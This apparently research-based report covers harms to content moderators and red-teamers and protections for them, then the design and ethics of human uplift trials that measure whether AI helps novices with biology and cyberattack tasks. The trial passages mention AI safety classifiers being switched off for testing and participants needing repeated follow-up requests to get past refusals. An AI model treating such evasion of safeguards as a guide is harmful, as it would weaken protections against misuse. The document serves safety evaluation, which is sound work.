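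In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe the clinical case of a moderator with PTSD whom they saw at a Barcelona hospital. Together with the interviews, this case is enough to treat PTSD as a real hazard of moderation, but the evidence does not show that most moderators have it. There is no comparable clinical study of annotators of abusive text, and the data labellers in Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group did not expect to see such material.

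### Claims in court

The largest set of diagnoses comes from a lawsuit that former Facebook moderators in Nairobi, Kenya, brought in 2023 against Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractors. In December 2024 the claimants' lawyers filed reports by Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, who had assessed 144 of about 185 claimants and diagnosed PTSD in all 144. The symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, mostly at least a year after the person had left the job.

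These assessments are closer to diagnoses than questionnaire scores are, and there are too many to dismiss easily. But they cannot be used to estimate a rate for moderators in general. The claimants had chosen to sue, those assessed had volunteered, and there was no comparison group. Some had also lost their jobs and faced money troubles, which could worsen symptoms. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation. It said it required contractors to provide counselling, round-the-clock support and private healthcare, and that moderators could blur or mute content. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal had ruled that Meta could face trial there, even though contractors had employed the moderators.

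Facebook had already settled a similar case in the United States, which the moderator Selena Scola brought in 2018. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2020 settlement at $52 million. It covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators, each of whom could receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to provide tools that muted sound and showed video in black and white, and regular sessions with mental health professionals. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses. Spence and DeMarco report that a Spanish court did find a work-related cause in one moderator's case.

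The best-known dispute over annotation concerns Sama, one of the contractors in the Kenyan lawsuit. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter for such text. Workers told the magazine that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and had too little access to counselling. Sama said the number was 70 and that therapists were available. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that there were limits on their exposure. In July 2023 several of the workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

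In January 2025, contractors for Scale AI, a US supplier of training data, sued the company in federal court in California. They alleged that they had developed PTSD and other conditions after working with disturbing material about violence and abuse without proper warning or support. Scale replied that it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. The case is especially relevant to red-teaming because the contractors said they had to invent disturbing prompts as well as read them.

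### Caps, rotation and opt-outs

The most direct way for an employer to reduce harm is to limit how much disturbing material each person sees. The two surveys by Spence and colleagues support this, since daily exposure was associated with more distress. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear relationship between symptoms and hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers already capped it. With so little variation in exposure, the study can't show much about the effect of hours, including whether eight hours a day would be as safe as three.

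Employers can get around a cap on hours by raising the hourly quota. If they halve the hours and double the quota, workers see just as much material. A cap should therefore also limit the number of items and take account of their severity, since an hour of reading insults differs from an hour of viewing child abuse material.

Rotation moves people between kinds of material, or gives them weeks away from the worst of it. Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea from social work, where managers can vary each worker's cases to prevent exhaustion, and suggest that red-teamers should work on a range of projects. Rotation might spare one person a year of racist role-play, but it could also expose more people to some of the worst material. No trial has compared rotation with specialisation among moderators or red-teamers.

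An opt-out lets people refuse a topic. It especially makes sense for people whose personal history makes one kind of material unusually painful, because an employer should not have to ask about that history. But the choice is only nominal if people lose pay or future work by refusing. An employer could make the choice more real by offering another task at the same rate and not asking for a reason.

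### Blurring, greyscale and sound

Software can blur images that moderators have to see. Das and colleagues compared six displays with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 assignments per display. Each worker sorted nine images, a mixture of sexual, violent and safe ones. One display had no blur, and two had a fixed blur, either medium or strong. The other three started with a strong blur that workers could change. In one, they could lighten it with a slider, and in the other two they could uncover small areas by clicking or by hovering with the mouse.

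A fixed medium blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by about 27. When workers could remove the blur, accuracy stayed within 5 points of the result for clear images, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers who could remove it with a slider also reported more positive feelings than those who saw clear images. But the test covered only nine images in about a quarter of an hour, so it is a poor model of a job that lasts for years.

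Das and colleagues also describe a 2019 trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, who studied Google moderators working on their real review queues. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then 76 switched to greyscale images and 37 to blurred ones for another two weeks. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which moderators found irritating. Neither tool changed negative feelings. Since no group kept the original images throughout, some of the change may have had other causes.

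Later experiments, however, found that neither blurring images nor showing them in greyscale reduced anxiety, low mood or intrusive memories. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 309 people in a simulated moderation task to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in blurred, greyscale or unmodified form. In the second, 365 people chose the format themselves, selecting blur 14% of the time and greyscale 16%. One possible explanation for the results is that people imagine the details they cannot see. McDonough and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Meta's image tools do not reduce harm.

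The experiments measured immediate reactions, so a small benefit that accumulates over months remains possible. But they give employers no reason to replace limits on exposure with blurring. A blur that workers can remove has little effect on accuracy, and some people may prefer it. Sound may matter more, since moderators told Spence and colleagues, in interviews that Pendse and colleagues cite, that video affected them far more with the sound on. Muting takes little effort and is easy to reverse, though researchers have yet to show that it prevents illness.

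### A pane of imaginary glass

Advice on coping is often borrowed from other professions without being tested. Pendse and colleagues repeat a suggestion from journalists' guides that people imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this on 202 online workers, who each judged 32 images. Half were told to imagine the glass, described where it would stand, and were reminded three times during the task. They had as many intrusive memories as the control group, and the instruction made no difference to anxiety or mood.

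Cook and colleagues tested another plausible safeguard by showing people cheerful or awe-inspiring pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks in simulated moderation. The pictures seem to have done harm, since McDonough and colleagues report that experienced moderators became more stressed.

Such results are a good reason to test protections before making them routine, even though the tests show people disturbing images. McDonough and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and let participants leave without penalty. At the end, participants wrote down a happy memory and received contact details for support services. Someone who sees 32 similar images in the first hour of a moderation job is not guaranteed comparable safeguards.

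Pendse and colleagues also suggest practices that actors use to leave a role behind. A red-teamer might use a separate account and persona for adversarial work, then close the account and talk with colleagues about how the role felt. These practices address moral injury more directly than blurring the screen does, but nobody has tested them on red-teamers. A study comparing teams with and without them would be simple to run.

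### Counselling, colleagues and screening

Counselling is the protection companies mention most often. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma than those who did not, but they were no less distressed overall. About 61% of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health, but these answers do not establish how well it works. The comparison between users and non-users could also hide a real benefit, because people who are suffering have more reason to seek help.

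About three in ten moderators were at least somewhat worried about confidentiality, and those who were worried had more distress and secondary trauma than the others. An employer can address this worry by using an outside counselling provider and promising in writing not to receive any information about individuals. Some moderators stay silent because they do not want to traumatise the counsellor. Counsellors who already know the work may reassure them.

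Low use of a counselling service is poor evidence that nobody needs it. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who treat such events as safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists. People may not recognise their distress, may feel ashamed of it, or may become ill after the event.

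Many moderators prefer to talk to colleagues. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, moderators who talked to colleagues about difficult material, or who heard how their work had helped users, were less distressed. After the researchers controlled for these factors and for guilt about taking breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that good support reduces the effect of exposure. The survey cannot establish this, because distressed people may withdraw from colleagues, and daily exposure may be more common in badly run workplaces. Peer support is still worth offering, as long as the company pays for the time and does not use it to replace professional care.

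The longest follow-up studied a resilience programme at TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to other firms. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 311 moderators who attended sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. Secondary trauma scores stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, which counts as low. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

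Savio and colleagues are too generous in seeing these stable scores as a sign that the programme may protect moderators. Everyone in the sample had stayed for at least five months, so the study missed anyone who quit earlier in distress. Only 131 people remained at the last measurement, and there was no control group. Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to withhold the programme from people at risk, but this assumes that it works. They could have compared it with another form of support, as they suggest for future studies.

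The study also had a conflict of interest. All its authors worked for TaskUs, and the company's ethics board exempted the study from review, though an outside researcher chaired the board. Moderators gave written consent, and the researchers promised them that their answers would not affect their jobs. An independent team could make that promise more credibly.

TaskUs also screens applicants. *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* describes a 67-item questionnaire on topics such as stress management and recovery from being startled. Tests on large samples in the Philippines showed adequate reliability and validity, but the paper describes the work as preliminary. To show that screening prevents harm, researchers would have to follow people after hiring and find that the scores predicted who became ill.

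Robot researchers also excluded volunteers whose health put them at risk, but those people lost little by missing a trial, while a rejected moderator loses a job. Screening can also encourage an employer to blame later illness on a worker's weakness. Combining screening with regular check-ups and an easy transfer to other work would be safer.

People may need help after they leave the job. Contract workers often lose access to counselling just when they have time to notice their symptoms. An employer could pay for care for a fixed period after a contract ends, and contact former workers rather than wait for them to ask. Following up with them would also fill the largest gap in the research, since nearly all studies include only people still in the job.

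### Company practice and union demands

Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its account of its external red-teaming, recognises the risk of psychological harm and the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Anthropic consulted content-safety specialists about protecting the several hundred crowdworkers in its early project and surveyed workers' wellbeing. Gillespie and colleagues list measures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft documents, including content warnings, breaks, opt-outs, mood checks and a choice of topics.

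UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, published proposals for moderators in June 2025 with an alliance of moderators' unions. The unions call for limits on exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, training, living wages, the right to organise, and round-the-clock mental health care that continues after moderators leave the job.

The companies' and unions' approaches overlap on pay and mental health care, but they divide responsibility differently. Under the companies' measures, a worker usually has to notice the strain and skip a task, take a break or ask for help. The unions want limits that apply to everyone, including people who feel fine or are afraid to complain. Their approach is better suited to harm that builds up slowly, because people may not notice it in time. It also deals with quotas, which can make a promised break useless.

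No trial has tested either approach as a whole. The surveys offer some support for the unions' exposure limits, and a cap is easier to check than a general promise of support. The companies' mood checks could complement a cap, provided managers do not see the results. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring wellbeing can turn into surveillance, and that employers may avoid measuring harm because the findings could make them liable.

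### Subcontractors and secrecy

Both approaches are harder to apply when one company writes the task and another employs the worker. A lab may decide what people have to read and how soon it needs the results, while a contractor sets pay, quotas and access to counselling. The contractor may not know how disturbing the next batch will be, and the lab may not know whether anyone took the promised breaks. For example, OpenAI's response about Sama described the protections as it had understood them, but the workers' accounts were different.

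A contractor that competes on price has a reason to spend less on its workers' care. Pendse and colleagues cite a moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist because she lacked insurance. A lab could reduce this problem by writing exposure caps and counselling into the contract, paying for them separately from the labels, and letting an independent inspector interview workers without a manager present.

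Confidentiality agreements make it harder to check whether workers are protected. A lab has good reasons to keep a newly discovered way around its safeguards secret, but workers who sign a broad agreement may think they can't describe their working day to a journalist, a union or even a doctor. Those who leave may be unable to warn the people who replace them.

Not talking about the work may also affect health. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of depression. Among those with a qualifying trauma, they also had more symptoms of PTSD. The survey did not cover whether a contract had kept them silent, and people who feel unwell may talk less anyway. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover emotional experiences, which would allow red-teamers from different companies to support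 one another. Workers should not have to guess what they may discuss, and an agreement can protect technical details while stating that they may talk about their symptoms, their working conditions and the general nature of what they saw.

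## How do uplift studies measure dangerous AI help without creating danger?

A red-teamer can show that an AI system will describe how to do something dangerous, but not whether the description would enable anyone to do it. People misread good instructions and follow bad ones, and much laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. A human uplift study therefore measures what people can do with and without AI. Researchers have to choose the task carefully, because a dangerous one could cause the harm they want to prevent.

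### Two groups and a proxy task

Researchers usually recruit people who lack a skill and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. An attacker without AI would still have search engines and online videos, so comparing AI users with people who had no help would overstate the AI's effect. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

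If 10% of the internet group and 15% of the AI group succeed, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Both figures are useful because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is a threefold uplift, but almost everyone still fails.

Both groups attempt a proxy task, which needs skills similar to those of a dangerous task but has a harmless result. Scorers should not know which group produced each result, because their expectations of AI might affect how they judge borderline cases. Participants, however, know whether they have a chatbot. Those in the internet group may be disappointed and try less hard, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

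Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the AI system's safeguards on. A study that leaves them on measures the help an ordinary user gets from the released product, while one that turns them off comes closer to measuring the help available to someone who has found a way around them.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) The interviews covered 16 studies, each with anywhere from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. Seven looked at least partly at whether AI could help an attacker.

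### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) Between June and August 2025, the team ran 39 four-hour sessions for 153 novices in a biosafety level 2 laboratory in Massachusetts. Laboratories at this level, the second of four, are equipped for organisms that pose a moderate hazard. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many knew some of the theory.

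All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the team assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous requests. The internet group's devices and network blocked AI tools, and nobody in either group was allowed to message anyone for help. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

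Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

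Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected the samples, and the team shuffled samples from both groups together before measuring them. After the trial, the researchers lowered the yield required for success on one task to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material. Because of the blinding, they did not yet know who had used AI and could not choose a threshold to favour either group.

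Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But people who were struggling may have been more likely to drop out, so the full-sample comparison is more reliable.

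The AI group also had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after the main one, partly because so few people had completed the core tasks.

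### Too hard to measure

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% to complete them with it. On those assumptions, about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

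By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, having a 90% chance of detecting that increase would require about 440 people in each group, exposing nearly six times as many novices to laboratory hazards. Easier tasks could produce a clearer answer with fewer people, but success at them might reveal less about an attacker's chances. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have the large effect its designers expected, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

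The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem: so many participants succeeded without AI that it had little room to help. Ten employees tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Within two attempts, three of the five people without AI and four of the five with it completed the three-day procedure. Laboratory tests confirmed the product for two people without AI and three with it. An expert also helped participants who were stuck, which made the two groups harder to compare.

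Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI and where they fail, not on statistical significance. Close observation can reveal a lot with few participants. But a government that wants to know whether AI doubles the number of capable attackers needs an estimate of the effect's size, which a study of ten people can't provide.

### Work on a computer

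Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) avoided laboratory hazards in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by giving participants problems to solve at a computer. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a training-data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote code, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Some of the material concerned dangerous pathogens, which participants could study without handling them.

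Novices' estimated accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly 3.5 times as high. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, treats an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. The gain is still large, and proportionally much larger than the Massachusetts trial found on any of its tasks. Answering a question about a procedure doesn't require steady hands or the ability to recognise unhealthy cells.

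The researchers also assigned participants less rigorously than in the laboratory trials. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while the researchers assigned each of the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, to one condition. Alternation controls for differences between people, but it isn't a full substitute for random assignment.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting around safeguards. The figure comes mainly from what participants wrote after each task, and they may not have mentioned every refusal. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports more obstruction in a cybersecurity trial. Half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three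 follow-up requests.

RAND, a US research institute, ran that trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. It gave 157 people computer-security challenges that mimicked stages of an attack, and gave half of the people access to AI. AI did not improve completion of whole attacks by a statistically significant amount, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but these differences were also uncertain.

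### Accidents in the laboratory

The main risks to participants in an uplift study are accidents and the legal or psychological consequences of attempting work that looks harmful. The biology studies protected participants mainly against accidents. The table compares their arrangements.

| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 laboratory employees | 57 novices, including company staff |
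| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | One three-day laboratory task, with two attempts | Written and coding problems |
| Ethics board | Advarra, a commercial board | The laboratory's own board | None named |
| Main protection | Safety training and harmless materials | Constant observation and harmless materials | No physical materials |
| Pay | Hourly, with a completion bonus | Not stated | $28 or $50 an hour |

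In the Massachusetts trial, participants gave written consent and completed safety training online and in person before starting. The researchers emphasised in the consent materials that people could leave without penalty and keep their pay for the time they had worked. Even a participant who succeeded at every task would not have made anything dangerous. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria and the virus do not cause disease, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody carried a product from one to the next.

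Romero-Severson and colleagues set out a stricter standard, under which a suitable task uses no hazardous materials and no likely mistake can create any. A task using two harmless chemicals would fail if mixing them produced a toxic gas, even if the correct procedure kept them apart. This is a sensible rule for novices, because their mistakes are part of what the researchers are studying.

The AI system can itself cause an accident. When researchers preparing the Los Alamos pilot tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound, it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. That mistake wasted time, but a confident mistake about a centrifuge or a hot plate could injure someone. Participants may be least able to spot such a mistake, since the study deliberately recruits people who don't know how the equipment works.

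For this reason, constant observation is a stronger safeguard than training alone. Observers watched the Los Alamos participants throughout. In the larger trial, people worked independently, without technical instruction or information about the equipment. The description of its methods does not mention an observer for each person. Watching 153 people closely for eight weeks would be expensive, and help from observers could spoil the comparison. But an observer can stop an unsafe act without explaining how to do the task properly, if the team agrees beforehand on when to step in.

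None of the three biology studies reports adverse events in the main text of its paper, even to state that there were none. This is a serious omission in the two laboratory studies. Hong and colleagues write that their trial satisfies CONSORT 2025, a standard for randomised trials under which researchers should report harms in each group. Even a count of zero would have been useful. By the rule of three, no serious injuries among 153 people would put the upper limit on the risk at about 2% per person.

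Outsiders know even less about studies that stay private. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely to appear because of commercial or security concerns. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. One expert complained that companies' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a test or planned something. If a company leaves out such basic details, readers are unlikely to learn whether anyone was hurt or upset. A company could publish how many participants were injured or withdrew without revealing the task.

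### Legal and psychological risks

A participant may spend weeks searching for information about viruses or ways to break into computers. To someone unaware of the study, those searches could look like preparation for a crime. An AI provider might suspend a participant's personal account, or an employer might misunderstand an old search history.

The Massachusetts trial reduced this risk by providing laptops and phones for the work. It also gave participants pseudonyms, though mainly to keep the scoring blind. But software recorded their searches and conversations with AI. Researchers need such detailed records to see how AI helped, but the records could embarrass someone if they leaked. A consent form should explain who can see them, when the researchers will delete them, and whether a court could demand them.

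Cybersecurity studies carry a more direct legal risk. Breaking into a practice system with its owner's permission is lawful, but a participant who follows an AI system's suggestion to scan a real company's network may commit an offence. A network with no connection to outside targets protects participants better than a written rule against attacking them. If participants need to look things up online, researchers can give them a separate machine for that.

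Psychological harm is harder to predict. Growing harmless cells is unlikely to distress participants, but learning that the task stood in for part of a weapons programme might. Some may also be frightened by how much they achieved. Red-teamers have described guilt after persuading a chatbot to produce harmful text, and someone who plays an attacker for several days might feel similar guilt.

These studies provide almost no evidence about such reactions. Hong and colleagues gave participants a standard workload questionnaire and found similar frustration and effort in both groups. The questionnaire measured how hard the work felt but not whether its purpose troubled anyone. Zhang and colleagues asked people to write at least a paragraph after each task, suggesting topics such as where they had got stuck and how AI had helped. They could easily have added a question about distress.

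The Los Alamos participants were employees, as were most of the ten people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues, and employees may find it hard to refuse a task they dislike. Zhang and colleagues' ethics statement covers participants' privacy and the secrecy of the questions, but an outside ethics board could also have asked whether staff were free to refuse.

### What a harmless task leaves out

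The choices that protect participants also make them less like attackers. An expert on cyberattacks told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks were unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a study has to concentrate on one route to an attack, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

The Massachusetts trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the stages into a single project, and it simplified the DNA task. An attacker might get stuck at any of these points, and AI might help with some of them. Success at the separate tasks would therefore not have shown that a novice could make a dangerous virus. AI could also still be useful to an attacker despite the trial's low completion rate.

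These differences do not all bias the result in the same direction. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory and ready supplies, which would make an attacker's work easier. But they could work only during sessions, could not study at home and had to finish within eight weeks. An attacker might have years and a knowledgeable friend. AI might add less for someone with such a friend, or more for someone with time to learn to use it well.

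Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. In the Massachusetts trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. People who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that people learn by watching.

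Researchers could make a safe task more realistic by adding obstacles instead of hazards. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest limiting participants' time, leaving out some supplies or mislabelling samples. The first two seem reasonable, though time pressure can cause accidents. Mislabelling is more troubling because people in a laboratory rely on labels to stay safe. It would be acceptable only if every possible mix-up were harmless and participants had agreed in advance that some labels might be wrong.

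### Paying people to try harder

Real attackers may be highly motivated, while study participants paid by the hour earn the same however hard they try. A large reward for success would encourage them to persist and might raise completion rates enough to make the results clearer. It could also reveal help that AI gives only to people who keep asking after several poor answers.

But a reward for performance also gives the internet group a reason to use AI secretly. Paskov and colleagues note this trade-off, and Zhang and colleagues cite the lack of performance pay as a reason to believe their staff did not cheat. Some interviewed researchers monitored the internet group or offered an amnesty at the end, so that people could admit to cheating without losing money. An amnesty is an easy way to protect the data and is fairer to participants than surveillance alone.

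In a laboratory, a large reward could also endanger people. Someone who will lose $1,000 by missing a deadline may skip protective equipment, hide a spill or keep working while ill. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that payment should not be large enough to coerce people or make them feel indebted. Larger rewards are easier to justify for computer-based tasks, where rushing rarely injures anyone. For laboratory work, small rewards for each verified step would be safer than one large prize. Researchers should withhold these rewards for unsafe conduct but never for reporting an accident.

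### Experts as participants

The case for studying experts is that AI may make them dangerous first. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may act on it. Experts are also less likely to have an accident. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, AI access raised the accuracy of written plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 points among students, but neither increase was statistically significant. In RAND's easiest cyber challenge, novices seemed to gain more than experts. Who benefits most may depend on the task, since an expert needs little help with an easy one and a novice may fail a hard one even with AI.

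In an essay published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the Massachusetts trial argues that researchers should start piloting studies of expert teams, but acknowledges that these will be harder to run. Experts are more difficult to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs more careful oversight.

Experts also make it harder to keep a proxy task harmless. With a routine procedure, researchers can list the likely mistakes and check that none is dangerous. If they ask experts to design something new, they can't list every possible result in advance. An expert who learns a better method could also use it after the study, whereas a novice who has learned to grow cells is still far from being able to make a weapon.

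A reasonable compromise is to have experts plan on paper and carry out only steps that a biosafety committee already considers harmless. This loses some realism, because a plan may fail in the lab. But it would still show whether AI improves experts' decisions, the part of the work where their knowledge gives them the greatest advantage over novices.

### Results that age quickly

None of these results describes the AI systems of late 2026. Hong and colleagues began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only later in the trial, so participants with AI did not all have the same help throughout. There were four major model releases during the trial, according to the METR essay. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

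Newer evidence suggests the results are already too reassuring, at least for computer-based work. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that AI available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely accessible than the 2025 models had. They compared people with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. If an agent can do the work, it matters much less whether a novice can follow a chatbot's advice.

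Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Neither result shows how much a 2026 model would help a novice at the bench. Measuring that would take another laboratory trial, which would expose new participants to the same hazards.

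The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model released in between. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for an eight-week trial each time. This plan works best when the company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once people have downloaded a model to their own computers, the company can't take it back if a later trial finds substantial uplift.

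## Who protects people outside the study?

An uplift study can endanger other people even when it goes well for every participant. A participant might carry an infection home or later misuse a skill, and an attacker might learn something from the published paper. The third parties harmed in these ways would have had no chance to refuse. Ethics boards do little to protect them, partly because under US rules the boards are supposed to disregard one kind of harm.

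### The long-range-effects rule

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it reviews. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives a study's possible effect on public policy as an example. The Justice Department's version of the rule had the same instruction in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*.

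The idea that long-range effects fall outside a review board's remit came from the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report. In recommendations published in the Federal Register (1978), the commission added that such effects might matter to an institution deciding whether to allow the research, and that the board could advise the institution in such cases. The current rule keeps the exclusion but omits the part about advice. It also does not require university officials, who can block an approved study, to consider misuse.

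The exclusion has a good purpose. Without it, a board could reject a study of welfare payments because members feared the findings would lead to cuts, or a study of memory because advertisers might exploit the results. Members would be judging research by its politics or by guesses about distant events, and researchers would learn to avoid controversial questions.

This reasoning is weaker when the feared harm is a crime. A finding usually changes public policy through a debate where others can object, whereas an attacker needs nobody's agreement. The rule is also lopsided, because it excludes long-range effects as risks but still requires the board to weigh the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. A board reviewing an uplift study can therefore give it credit for helping governments prevent attacks, but can't count the possibility that it will help someone carry one out.

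It is unclear whether the exclusion covers skills that a participant keeps. "Knowledge gained in the research" could include what a novice learns in the lab, or it could mean only the study's findings, which fits the public policy example better. Even if it means only the findings, the approval criteria mention only risks to subjects, so a board has no clear duty to consider a participant's future victims. The commission also wanted researchers to tell subjects about any extra costs to them or to third parties, but the current consent rule mentions only costs to the subject.

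### Accidents, skills and publications

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, distinguishes biosafety (protection against accidents) from biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse). In an uplift study, a participant or a reader of the study could misuse what they learn. Different bodies review these risks, and some studies get no review from any of them.

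| Route to harm | Who may review it beforehand | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An accident during the study | A biosafety committee, and sometimes an ethics board | Hazards that aren't biological, and private laboratories with no duty to have a committee |
| Skills that a participant keeps | Usually nobody, unless the researchers or a funder choose to | Almost everything |
| Published methods or results | Dual-use reviewers for some biology, then the funder and the journal | Company reports and papers that researchers post online themselves |

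A biosafety committee checks whether a laboratory can contain the organisms it uses. Dual-use review covers research that could be used for good or harm. A funder can refuse to pay for a study or attach conditions to its money, but it may care more about getting an answer than about who else learns it. Journal editors see the work last, after the participants have gained their skills, and the researchers may have already posted the paper online.

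The Massachusetts laboratory trial shows how little attention the second route gets. The nine people who completed the core tasks kept whatever skill they had gained. To enrol, novices had to be adults who spoke adequate English and could attend throughout. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who could not finish the safety training or refused to follow the rules. Their listed criteria do not include a background check.

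That was probably reasonable, since universities teach similar techniques to thousands of students without vetting them, and a crude check could exclude harmless people. This reasoning would not apply if experts used AI to work out a method that no course teaches, so researchers planning such a study should decide beforehand who may learn the method.

### Should ethics boards protect bystanders?

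In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman opposed giving ethics boards the job of protecting third parties. One argument for that position is that boards exist because researchers need subjects to get their data, which gives them a motive to play down the danger. Researchers don't need bystanders in this way, and the risk to a bystander is more like the risk from a nearby factory, which society already handles through safety regulation and lawsuits. A board that also had to predict epidemics and crimes would have less time for subjects, and many of its predictions would be poor.

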